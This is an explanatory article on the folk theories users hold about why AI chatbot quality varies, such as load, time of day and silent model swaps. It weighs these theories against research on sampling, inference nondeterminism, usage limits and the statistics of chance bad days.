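# What users believe about why AI quality varies, and how those beliefs distort trust

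## What a folk theory is, and which ones people hold about AI services

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to write answers a fragment at a time. Users often find that the same service does well one day and badly the next. They see almost nothing of how it produces an answer, so they supply their own explanations: too many people are online, the company has quietly switched to a cheaper model, or the service was excellent at launch and has got worse since.

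One Reddit user compared an AI service's decline to watching a friend undergo a slow lobotomy, until the spark inside was out of reach. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) collected this complaint among thousands of others and interpreted it as grief over a version update. But the complaint, as paraphrased in the paper, doesn't name a cause, and several different events could explain the loss it describes.

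A folk theory is an informal explanation, true or false, that users build from experience and hearsay to account for how a system behaves. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) calls such a belief "folk" because a social group shares it and its members learn it from daily life or from each other. He calls it a "theory" because it uses abstractions that apply to similar cases, yields predictions and guides what people do. Kempton contrasts folk theories with "institutionalized" theories, which specialists learn from scientific literature or controlled experiments.

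A folk theory differs from a tested hypothesis in whether anyone has tested the claim. "Answers get worse on weekday afternoons" is a folk theory while people only repeat it in a forum. It becomes a tested hypothesis once someone sends a fixed set of questions at fixed hours, has the answers scored by a person who does not know when they were produced, and compares the result with a prediction written down beforehand.

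A mental model is one person's working picture of how a device or service operates. It may be entirely private, and it becomes a folk theory when it spreads. Researchers use the two terms loosely, and the ideas overlap. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, found four mental models in 21 interviews about chatbots and the services connected to them. Participants had a simpler and more consistent picture of third-party ecosystems such as ChatGPT's than of first-party ones such as Google Gemini's, and they trusted the third-party ones more. Kempton concedes that the word "theory" may suggest more coherence than people's beliefs have, and some of what users believe about AI is probably a handful of loose hunches.

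A conspiracy theory adds a secret plan by a group of people, and its believers tend to treat every denial as further proof. The belief in a hidden model swap comes closest, since it involves concealment. But it is ordinary to suspect a company of cutting costs without telling its customers, and outsiders can partly check whether it has. The suspicion becomes conspiratorial only when the person who holds it would accept no evidence against it.

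### Thermostats and news feeds

Kempton studied home thermostats, using exploratory interviews with 30 Michigan households, 8 in-depth interviews with 12 people, and automatic hourly records of thermostat settings in 26 New Jersey townhouses. Kempton inferred two theories from the interviews. Under the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches a single-speed furnace on and off to hold it steady. Under the valve theory, the dial works like a car's gas pedal, so a higher setting makes the furnace produce heat faster. Heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially correct, and reject the valve theory.

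The valve theory still guides behaviour. Its holders come home to a cold house, turn the dial well past the temperature they want, and turn it down later. They also adjust it often, because they believe a person has to balance the heat coming in against the heat leaking out. In one New Jersey house, somebody changed the setting at least hourly whenever anyone was awake, which fits the theory. Kempton did not interview that household, though, and admits that a family quarrel over the temperature could produce the same record.

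The study is useful because it shows how often the valve theory, though wrong, leads people to do the right thing. People who hold it turn the heat up in colder weather, which helps because the outlying rooms of many houses do cool down. The theory also correctly predicts that a lower setting at night saves fuel. One informant's husband, who held the feedback theory, thought that reheating the house in the morning would use up whatever the night had saved. Kempton is a little generous in also crediting the valve theory with the trick of overheating a cold room for a while so that a chilled person feels warm sooner, since someone who holds the feedback theory could do the same. The valve theory's drawbacks are wasted effort, and wasted fuel when somebody forgets to turn the dial back down.

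A folk theory is also hard to dislodge. Bill, one of Kempton's informants, remembered that his parents' furnace switched itself on and off at night, which a valve cannot do. He decided that some thermostats must be more sophisticated, but still believed that his own worked like a valve. Seven months later, he told Kempton that he had forgotten even that exception and had probably gone back to his old habits. Throughout, Bill called himself ignorant about thermostats, though he gave a complete account of how he thought they worked.

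An AI user can easily end up in Bill's position. Someone who suspects that a conversation has been switched to a weaker model starts a new one, gets a better answer, and takes this as confirmation. But the new answer might have been better even if the model had never changed, because chatbots choose their words partly at random (sampling), so a second try can produce a different answer.

Social media feeds are a closer comparison to AI than thermostats are, because the mechanism is out of sight and many users do not know it exists. In *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) interviewed 40 Facebook users, most of them daily users, about the News Feed, which shows only some of what a person's friends post. They found that 62.5% did not know Facebook selected posts at all. These users explained missing posts by saying they had scrolled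 too fast or visited too seldom. Participants also often thought a friend had decided to leave them out, hence the paper's title.

The researchers then showed each participant everything their friends had posted beside what Facebook had displayed. Those who had not known about the algorithm were surprised and angry. By the end of the session, most participants were content with their feeds. Two to six months later, their satisfaction was about the same as before the study, but knowing about the algorithm had made them more active on the site and given them a stronger sense of control. Of the 15 who had known from the start, 12 had inferred a filter after noticing that some friends turned up far more often than others, so ordinary users can reach a true belief about a system through comparison, without anyone explaining it to them.

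Once people know that a filter exists, they form many theories about it. The related study *First I “like” it, then I hide it* identified 10 folk theories of the feed by interviewing 40 Facebook users before, during and after they saw alternative displays of it. Joho the Blog's notes on a 2017 talk by Karrie Karahalios, a co-author of the 2015 paper (*[liveblog][PAIR] Karrie Karahalios*), describe one of the best known, the "personal engagement" theory: the more a user likes and clicks on a friend's posts, the more of that friend's posts appear. People act on such beliefs. Eslami and colleagues cite earlier research on teenagers who added product names to their posts because they thought Facebook ranked commercial words higher.

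The Facebook users who had never heard of a ranking algorithm blamed the parts of the system they knew about, which were themselves and their friends. Chatbot users mostly know about "the model" and the company, though many other parts of the system come between a question and its answer.

### The layers of an AI service

The bottom layer is the weights, the fixed numbers learned in training that make up a model. They do not wear out or change with ordinary use. Providers give finished sets of weights two kinds of names: a snapshot is a dated version meant never to change, while an alias is a name that the provider can point at newer versions. A programmer who requests a snapshot should get the same weights in June as in January, but one who requests an alias gets whichever version the provider has assigned to it that day. The names in a chatbot app's menu often work like aliases.

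The serving system is the hardware and software that run the model's weights and return answers. It processes several users' requests together on one machine (batching). It may also store the weights at lower precision (quantization), which makes the model cheaper to run but sometimes lowers quality. Many services add routing, which automatically sends each request to one of several models or servers.

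Quality also depends on the harness, which is the product around the model, including its hidden instructions, its tools and the way it handles memory. The harness can make the same model seem like two different ones in a phone app and a programming tool. Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers, also affects quality. Less thinking is faster and cheaper, but it tends to hurt answers most on hard problems.

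Suppose a paralegal uploads a forty-page contract to the same chatbot every Monday and asks for a list of the termination clauses. One Monday the list is two clauses short. "They changed the model," says the paralegal. Any of the following could have happened:

| Layer | What could have happened | Did the same weights answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider trained the model further and put the new version in place of the old one | No |
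| Alias | The provider pointed the menu name at a newer snapshot | No, though the old snapshot itself is unaltered |
| Routing | The router classed the request as easy and sent it to a smaller model | No, though neither model has changed |
| Serving system | A software fault corrupted part of the output, or the provider began to quantize the model | Yes with the fault; with quantization, a rounded copy of them |
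| Harness | The app now passes only the first thirty pages to the model | Yes |
| Reasoning effort | The provider lowered the default from high to medium | Yes |

The paralegal can't tell these possibilities apart, or rule out that nobody changed anything and this Monday's random draw was worse. Variation is any difference between answers to the same request, whether or not one of them is worse. Degradation is a fall in average quality, whatever the cause, intended or not. Two missing clauses on one Monday show variation at most, and only if the contract was the same as before. To show degradation, the paralegal would need to count misses across many contracts before and after the suspected change. Most complaints about AI quality are hard to judge mainly because they make claims about an average based on a few memorable answers.

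### The beliefs, stated as claims

Four beliefs come up again and again. Put exactly enough to test, they are:

1. Quality falls under load. For the same requests, answers are worse on average when more people are using the service.
2. Quality follows the clock or the calendar. For the same requests, average quality depends on the hour, the day of the week or the time of year.
3. The provider has secretly swapped in a weaker model. This is a silent downgrade: a deliberate, unannounced move to a cheaper or weaker service under the same name.
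4. Models decline after launch. For the same requests, a service with an unchanged name gives worse answers some weeks or months after release than it did at release.

The load belief is that answers get worse when a service is busy. Slow replies, error messages and usage caps at peak hours are signs of a busy service, but a user can encounter all of them without getting worse answers. For the belief to be true, heavy traffic has to affect the answers themselves, for example because a router sends the overflow to a smaller model or the service automatically cuts reasoning effort.

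Some users believe that answer quality depends on the time or date, but they seldom separate the two versions of this belief. In the first, the hour matters only because it indicates load, so "avoid American office hours" means avoiding the busiest times. In the second, the date itself matters. This is possible because a harness can include today's date in the hidden instructions, and any change in a model's input can change its output. A quiet public holiday should bring good answers under the first version, but not necessarily under the second.

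Silent downgrade is the most demanding of the four claims because the provider must have deliberately made the service cheaper to run or weaker, and kept quiet about it. A routing bug that sends requests to the wrong server can degrade the answers just as badly, but it isn't a silent downgrade because nobody chose it. A provider that quietly lowers the default reasoning effort to save money does fit the definition, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

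The belief that a service gets worse after launch doesn't specify a cause. It would be true if the provider silently downgraded the service, or if an alias were moved to a snapshot that happens to be worse at a particular user's work. Users can also get the impression of decline when the service hasn't changed, because those who were impressed in the first week go on to set harder tasks and get better at spotting mistakes.

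People tend to hold these beliefs together, thinking that the company swaps in a cheaper model at busy times and does it more freely once the launch publicity has died down. When a provider then admits a fault, the admission seems to confirm all of these beliefs, though it may concern only one. Incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI have confirmed parts of some of these claims, which is a good reason to consider each one separately.

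### Who holds them

Research on how people think chatbots work is recent and mostly covers more basic matters than quality. For *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) held focus groups with laypeople and sorted their folk theories into three areas: where a chatbot's knowledge comes from and how it works, what characteristics it has, and what users expect of it. Participants built their theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own use, and comparing chatbots to familiar objects, as Bill did with the gas pedal. These theories then shaped how they used the chatbots. Focus groups can show which ideas exist, but not how many people hold each one.

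In an August 2025 survey, the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot does when it responds to a question. The results are weighted to represent the country and have a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. *How do people think AI works? (2026)* reanalyses the public data. Of the respondents, 45% said the chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said a human in the background writes each reply. Only 28% correctly said that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, with 27% answering correctly and 44% choosing the database.

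The database answer matters for beliefs about quality, although the survey did not examine the connection. An unchanged database should return the same record every time, so someone who pictures a chatbot this way would not expect ordinary variation and could reasonably conclude from two different answers that somebody had altered something. It is unknown how many people reason this way. The questions were also multiple choice, and some respondents will have picked the option that seemed most plausible without already having a theory.

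In the same survey, when asked what it means for an AI to "hallucinate", the usual term for making things up, 18% guessed that the system gets overwhelmed by too many questions. This is close to the load belief, but they were guessing at the meaning of a word and were not asked whether answers get worse at busy hours. At most, the figure suggests that people readily think of overload as a reason for a machine to go wrong.

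The Reddit study by Li and colleagues includes complaints about versions and decline. The researchers used a language model (GPT-4.1-mini) to extract every mention of a risk from 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, written between November 2022 and June 2025. The study's percentages are shares of these mentions, not of users or posts. For example, the "Valid and Reliable" category accounts for 58.39%, or 18,863 of 32,302 mentions. "Opaque Model Versioning", the category nearest to suspicions that a model has been swapped, accounts for 0.54%, or roughly 175 mentions, and "Workload Overload" accounts for 0.31%, or about 100. The codebook also has entries for performance degradation and for degradation from quantization.

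Even read correctly, the small figures are weak evidence that the beliefs are rare. "Workload Overload" is grouped with rate limits and usage limits as an infrastructure complaint, so it may well consist mostly of complaints from people who could not get an answer rather than people who got a bad one. The sample also favours posts that Reddit users upvote, because the researchers' software collected top-ranking posts, and a person who complains ten times can be counted ten times.

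None of these studies measured how common the four beliefs are, but a survey could. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected metaphors for the Facebook News Feed and Twitter from 3,375 people, used a second sample of 1,547 to group the metaphors statistically into folk theories, and repeated the grouping with 1,597 more. The same method could work for beliefs about AI quality, provided that the questions distinguished "slower" from "worse" and separated the belief that a change happened from the belief that the provider intended it.

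## Why an unchanged model gives different answers

A chatbot's language model writes a new answer for every request, one word fragment (token) at a time, and usually picks each token partly at random. Two people who send the same question to the same model in the same minute should therefore expect different replies. Many people in the Searchlight Institute's survey wrongly thought that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database.

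### How a model picks its words

The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the text so far, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete.

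Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a small example. A customer writes to an AI support agent about a refund, and the model has only four possible next tokens, each of which stands for an action. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the token with the highest score. If token *i* has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

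$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

| Next token | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, about one customer in fifty gets a refusal, although the model's scores are the same for everyone. Lowering the temperature makes the replies more alike. Some services also discard the least likely tokens before picking one at random. For instance, a service that kept only the smallest set of top tokens covering 95% of the probability would rule out the refusal here.

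Always choosing the most likely token (temperature zero) can make text repetitive and sometimes makes a model less capable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of a set of software problems at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature zero. Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at 0.2 and at zero.

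Even programmers increasingly can't control a model's temperature. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends leaving it at 1.0 because lower values may cause looping or worse reasoning. Google ignores any other value on Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page. Claude Opus 4.7 has no working temperature setting either, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models.

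Each token becomes part of the text that the model continues, so a small early difference can change the rest of a long answer. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models, each in two harnesses, on 500 software problems. They repeated every combination ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 runs. With DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1, the median pair of runs on the same problem had diverged by the fifth token.

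In one pair of runs, the model Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. In one run, the model then wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class", searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it wrote "Let me check the Django source code", searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. A programmer who got the success on Monday and the failure on Tuesday might well suspect that somebody had changed the model.

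### Why temperature zero does not fix the answer

Both Django runs used temperature zero. At that setting the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, so their outputs should have been identical.

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes giving a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are correct.

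The cause is rounding. Computers store most such numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. Working from the left, it gets 1234, rounds this to 1230, adds the other 4 and rounds to 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, adds this to 1230 to get 1238, and rounds to 1240.

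A model does a huge number of additions for every token, and their order depends on the size of the batch, the group of requests being processed together. When the batch is large, the serving system can give each processor core whole sums, but when it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine the parts. This changes the order of addition, which changes the last digits of the result. The number of people using the service affects the batch size, so other people's requests can alter the arithmetic behind a user's answer, though none of their text enters it.

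Engineers have often blamed varying answers on a race between cores, in which the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains roughly this explanation, which Thinking Machines Lab quotes to correct it. The lab ran the same large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got identical results each time. According to the lab, a server that received exactly the same set of requests would return exactly the same answers, but users can't see or control what everyone else is asking.

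Rounding errors matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two answers differed from that point on. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the noise in token probabilities and found that it was significant for probabilities between 20% and 80% and almost absent near 0% or 100%.

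Factors besides batching can cause such differences. Yuan and colleagues also got different answers by changing the type or number of chips. To save work, serving systems often reuse stored calculations for text they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that this reuse can change an answer even when the server handles one request at a time.

Providers could remove most of this variation if they accepted slower service. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition, and all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar fix, off by default, for SGLang, a program for running models. By November 2026, Xin, Feng and colleagues had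 cut the extra time per token to between 4% and 17% (*Detent*). These fixes would make answers repeatable only at temperature zero, or if the provider also fixed the random draws.

### A changed answer is not a worse one

The number of people using a service can therefore change an answer. The rounding errors that cause this don't make wrong answers more likely overall, so they don't support the belief that average quality falls under load.

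To test this, Xin and colleagues gave two open models 1,319 grade-school maths problems. They ran the models at temperature zero on SGLang with its standard settings and changed only the load. They sent the server 8 problems at a time, then 64, then all of them at once, which overloaded it.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems where the text changed with load | 790 (60%) | 484 (37%) |
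| Problems where the final answer changed | 33 (2.5%) | 16 (1.2%) |
| Correct, 8 at a time | 93.71% | 94.69% |
| Correct, 64 at a time | 93.93% | 94.92% |
| Correct, all at once | 94.01% | 94.62% |

Qwen got its highest score when the server was overloaded and Llama got its lowest, but each model's best and worst results were only four problems apart, which is well within chance. About as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Someone who checked only whether the text had changed would conclude that load matters a great deal, even though it had no clear effect on the scores.

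These problems were easy, and small errors can grow more in the longer answers that harder problems need. The experiment also tested only how load affects the arithmetic. Only tests of live services, such as a time-of-day study of GPT-4o, can show whether companies also change the service at busy times.

Yuan and colleagues' best-known result is a good reason to distrust a benchmark score from a single run. They ran a small reasoning model at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, and its accuracy on the AIME'24 maths test had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. That test has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a 500-problem test, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. When the researchers used ordinary sampling and averaged 64 runs of AIME'24, the standard deviation across hardware set-ups was below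 1 point for all four models they tried. The result gives no reason to think that busy servers give worse answers, and in their tests smaller batches tended to produce more numerical noise than larger ones.

### The arithmetic of bad days

Even if average quality never moves, some people will have terrible days. Suppose that a model succeeds on 80% of tasks, that each attempt is independent of the others, and that a user does ten tasks a day. The chance of failing at five or more is

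$$\sum_{k=5}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.2^{k}\,0.8^{10-k}\approx 3.3\%$$

| Failures out of ten | Chance | Users out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 107,000 |
| 1 | 26.8% | 268,000 |
| 2 | 30.2% | 302,000 |
| 3 | 20.1% | 201,000 |
| 4 | 8.8% | 88,000 |
| 5 or more | 3.3% | 33,000 |

On any given day, about 33,000 out of a million such users will see the service fail at least half the time, even though it hasn't changed. Over 20 working days, each user has a 49% chance of at least one day like this.

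Failures also bunch together more than most people expect. In a working week of fifty tasks, 27% of users will fail three times in a row, and a streak like that feels as if it must have a cause. If one in a hundred of the 33,000 people posts about it, there will be 330 complaints in a day, and everyone who complains will find hundreds of others who noticed the same thing. People who had an ordinary day have no reason to post. More of the complaints will also come from busy hours, because people attempt more tasks then.

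A terrible day is usually followed by a better one. Someone who failed at five or more tasks on Tuesday still has a 97% chance of failing at fewer than five on Wednesday. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Extreme results are usually due in large part to luck, which does not carry over to the next attempt. Users tend to credit whatever they did in between, such as starting a new chat, waiting until evening or complaining until the company "fixed it". Likewise, the 107,000 people who get ten out of ten on their first day will average eight on their second, and some will decide the service has become worse.

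A terrible day is still some evidence of a fault. If the success rate fell to 70%, the share of users with terrible days would rise from 3.3% to 15%. A user who thought there was a 5% chance of such a fall should therefore raise that estimate to about 19% after one terrible day, which is enough to justify keeping a record for a week or two. A provider that measured success across all million users would see terrible days rise from 33,000 to 150,000 and would know that the rate had fallen.

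The calculation assumes that every task has the same, independent chance of success, which isn't true of real tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding set-up five times on 32 test scenarios. Fifteen passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 passed on some runs and failed on others. If five of a user's ten tasks always succeed and the other five succeed 60% of the time, the average is still 80%, but terrible days fall to about 1%. Terrible days become more common if hard tasks tend to arrive together. A user who alternates between easy days with 95% success and hard days with 65% also averages 80%, but has a terrible day 12% of the time. The true number could therefore easily be several times smaller or larger than 33,000.

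One person's experience would be a poor guide even if the model had changed. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each combination of agent and model 52 times. The larger of two related models was clearly better on average, but the smaller one did better in 28% of comparisons between single runs, so a user secretly moved to the smaller model could have seen an improvement on that task. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a two-point change on their 500-problem test takes about nine full runs of each version, and a one-point change takes 36.

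### A month of asking the same questions

Most of this evidence comes from APIs or research servers. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) uses answers from consumer chat pages instead. Every day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot set-ups to score the long-term effect on the United States of 40 presidential actions (from −5 to +5) and 15 hypothetical reforms (from 1 to 5). The set-ups were Mistral, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of reasoning effort.

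Each set-up received the questions twice in a row in fresh chats, with identical wording and order. The order changed from one day to the next. This design makes it possible to compare several kinds of variation on one scale. For the presidential actions, the average differences were:

| Comparison | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day, identical prompt | 0.27 to 0.39 for Claude and Gemini; 0.55 for Mistral |
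| Extra difference on the next day, with the questions in a new order | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| Further difference at 25 days apart | 0.06 to 0.14, except for Mistral |
| Different chatbots on the same day | 0.67 to 0.88; 0.38 between the two Opus settings |

For every chatbot except Mistral, random variation within a single day was larger than the additional variation over a month. After 25 days, these chatbots' scores differed from their own earlier scores by 0.46 to 0.62 points, less than different chatbots differed from each other on the same day. Few of these differences would change whether an action was judged good or bad. Two runs of the same set-up on the same day disagreed on that judgment in under 1% of cases for Claude, 2.3% for Mistral and almost 4% for Gemini.

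Vasilyev attributes the overnight jump to the new question order, because one more day of news can hardly change a judgment of something a president did years ago. This is plausible, but the order changed every day, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the order from the effect of the date. The result still suggests that people who compare today's answer with last week's need to use exactly the same prompt, including parts that seem irrelevant.

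Mistral was the exception because its system changed mid-month, when the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its product on 27 September. On screen, incognito mode was renamed "Temporary chat", and the separate "Think" option disappeared a day later. The answers changed much more. Comments on the presidential actions grew from an average of 31 characters to 90, average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and the average score, ignoring sign, fell from 3.20 to 2.50. Mistral's release notes had announced that accounts would migrate in phases from 14 September, but the company did not say which model the new version used.

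A regular user of Mistral who thought the chatbot had changed that week would have been right. The new system's two daily runs agreed with each other more closely than before, and its scores for the presidential actions moved 40% closer to the other chatbots' average. Neither change makes it more accurate, and the questions have no agreed answers that could show whether it had got worse.

Vasilyev also found two temporary shifts in Claude. On six days in September, Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January. On those days its comments were 16% longer and it rated the reforms as less contested, which suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name. A model's account of itself is weak evidence, but here it changed on the same days as the answers.

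On five days between 15 and 21 September, Opus 5 became more neutral at both effort settings. At the higher setting, the share of zero scores rose from 2.5% to 14%. Vasilyev picked out those five days after seeing the data, which makes a pattern look stronger than it is, but the difference between all the days before 22 September and all the days from then on is still significant on 11 of 12 measures. The shift ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic had published no change to Opus 5's hidden instructions during the month, and Vasilyev does not know what caused the shift.

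## The belief that quality falls at busy times

People who say a chatbot is bad at busy times may mean that its answers are slow, that the company allows them fewer answers, that the answers are different, or that the answers are worse. Slow answers and tight limits are real, and batching can change an answer's wording without making it less accurate on average. This section is about the belief that answers get worse, and there is little evidence for it.

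### Slow answers and tight limits

On Wednesday 21 January 2026, Anthropic ran short of computing capacity for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For almost an hour and a half, some customers who used the model through its API, which lets other software send it requests, got slower responses and more errors, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026). The trouble started at 6 a.m. in California, when it was 9 a.m. in New York and afternoon in most of Europe. It ended when Anthropic added servers. The company did not report any effect on the quality of the answers that customers received.

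Two months later, Anthropic began to vary Claude's usage limits by time of day. Claude has five-hour limits, which cap how much a person can use it before having to wait. From 26 March, people on the free, Pro and Max plans used up this allowance faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, though their weekly limits stayed the same. In TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026), Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before. On the Max 20x plan, the share was around 2%, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

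Earlier in March, Anthropic had instead offered double the usual five-hour allowance outside the same weekday hours, according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). The peak-hour penalty lasted about six weeks for many paying programmers. On 6 May, the company removed it from Claude Code, its programming tool, for Pro and Max subscribers, Ars Technica reported in *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, Anthropic attributed the higher limits to new computing capacity.

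Since 16 August 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek has charged half as much at off-peak hours as at peak hours (DeepSeek, 2026). A million tokens of output from its V4-Pro model cost $3.96 at peak hours and $1.98 at other times. DeepSeek aims to get customers to move work to less congested periods, according to Rai (2026) in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*.

On 25 August, OpenAI restored five-hour limits for Plus subscribers who use ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex. *Bad news* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company wanted to manage its computing resources, but the limits do not depend on the time of day.

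A company that is short of chips can make users wait, turn them away, ration their use or charge them more, all without lowering the quality of its answers. But the rationing also confirms that the shortage is real, so companies do have a motive to serve something cheaper when demand is high.

Usage limits can also make a person's results worse without any change to the model. According to TechRadar, Claude subscribers who reach a five-hour limit have to wait or use a less premium model. Someone who reaches the limit at 9 a.m. in California and switches to the lesser model does get worse answers at a busy hour. Anthropic announced the March change in Shihipar's posts on X, not from its official account, so many people who hit the new limit may not have known why.

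The kind of work people do also changes over the day. Someone who asks for a tax analysis at 10 a.m. and a film recommendation at 10 p.m. will probably see more failures in the morning. The belief is worth testing only by comparing answers to the same requests at busy and quiet times.

### Three months of one physics question

Quality could plausibly fall at busy times. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, list several ways a provider could keep an overloaded service fast. It could shorten users' prompts before the model reads them, send some requests to a quantized copy of the model, or restrict the model to a smaller vocabulary. Each can lower quality, so if a provider used them only at busy hours, quality would rise and fall with the working day and week.

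Tschisgale and Wulff looked for such a pattern by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, collecting 6,930 answers. They requested a dated snapshot through the API and kept the instructions and temperature fixed, so no new model version or change to the ChatGPT app should have affected the results.

The question, from the German Physics Olympiad, offers four statements about how long two batteries can power two light bulbs, only one of which is true. The researchers gave the model a quarter of a point for each statement it judged correctly, and it averaged 0.632 out of 1. The scores had no significant upward or downward trend over the three months.

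The researchers averaged each batch of ten answers and used Fourier analysis, which breaks an irregular line into regular waves of different lengths and measures the strength of each. They then shuffled the averages 1,000 times. They counted a wave as significant if it was stronger than the wave of the same length in 95% of the shuffled versions.

Six waves passed, with lengths of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute 20.3% of the variance in the averages to them. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely numbers spread. Together, the waves produce a swing of about 14 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers interpret the pattern as a daily rhythm that changes over the week. They suggest server load as the cause but say they have not shown it.

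The paper's figures suggest that the rhythm is mostly or entirely due to chance. If it were real, it would strongly support the belief. The calculations below are not in the paper, but they use only its published numbers and settings.

Individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.260. If the model never changed, and each answer were an independent draw, averages of ten answers should have a tenth of the variance of single answers:

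$$\frac{0.260^2}{10}=0.00676$$

The paper does not print the variance of the averages, but it can be worked out. The strengths of the six waves add up to 0.001392, which the paper equates with 20.3% of the total:

$$\frac{0.001392}{0.203}\approx 0.00686$$

The averages therefore varied only about 1.5% more than they would have if the time made no difference. With 702 averages, chance alone typically moves the variance by about 5% in either direction. If a real rhythm had accounted for a fifth of the variance, it would have added to the random variation and raised the total to about 0.0083.

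Six waves could have passed the test even if there was nothing to find. The analysis tested about 87 frequencies at the 5% level, so about four should pass by chance. If the tests were independent, six or more would pass about 27% of the time. The tests are not quite independent, because the method blurs neighbouring frequencies together, and the 7.3-day and 5.5-day waves are neighbours.

False alarms would produce a figure similar to the paper's 20.3%. With the paper's settings and way of counting variance, a random series has on average about 1.7% of its variance at each frequency, and a wave must have about 3% to pass. Any six waves that pass will therefore add up to at least about 18%. The 14-point swing comes from the same six waves, so it is no more reliable.

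The lengths of the waves also match server load poorly. Demand follows a daily cycle, but the analysis found no significant wave at 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff argue that a daily rhythm that varies over the week would split into two waves, at about 28 and 21 hours. The 21.0-hour wave fits this well and the 30.9-hour wave fits it loosely. But a rhythm that was simply stronger on weekdays would leave a 24-hour wave as well. For that wave to disappear, the good hours on some days would have to be the bad hours on others, and office traffic doesn't follow that pattern.

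The paper explains the 9.6-hour wave with a predicted wave at 9.2 hours, which it gets by combining a twice-daily rhythm with a weekly one. Two cycles a day plus or minus one cycle a week actually gives waves of 11.2 and 12.9 hours. More complicated combinations would come closer to 9.6 hours, but if all of them are allowed, the theory predicts a wave near almost any length.

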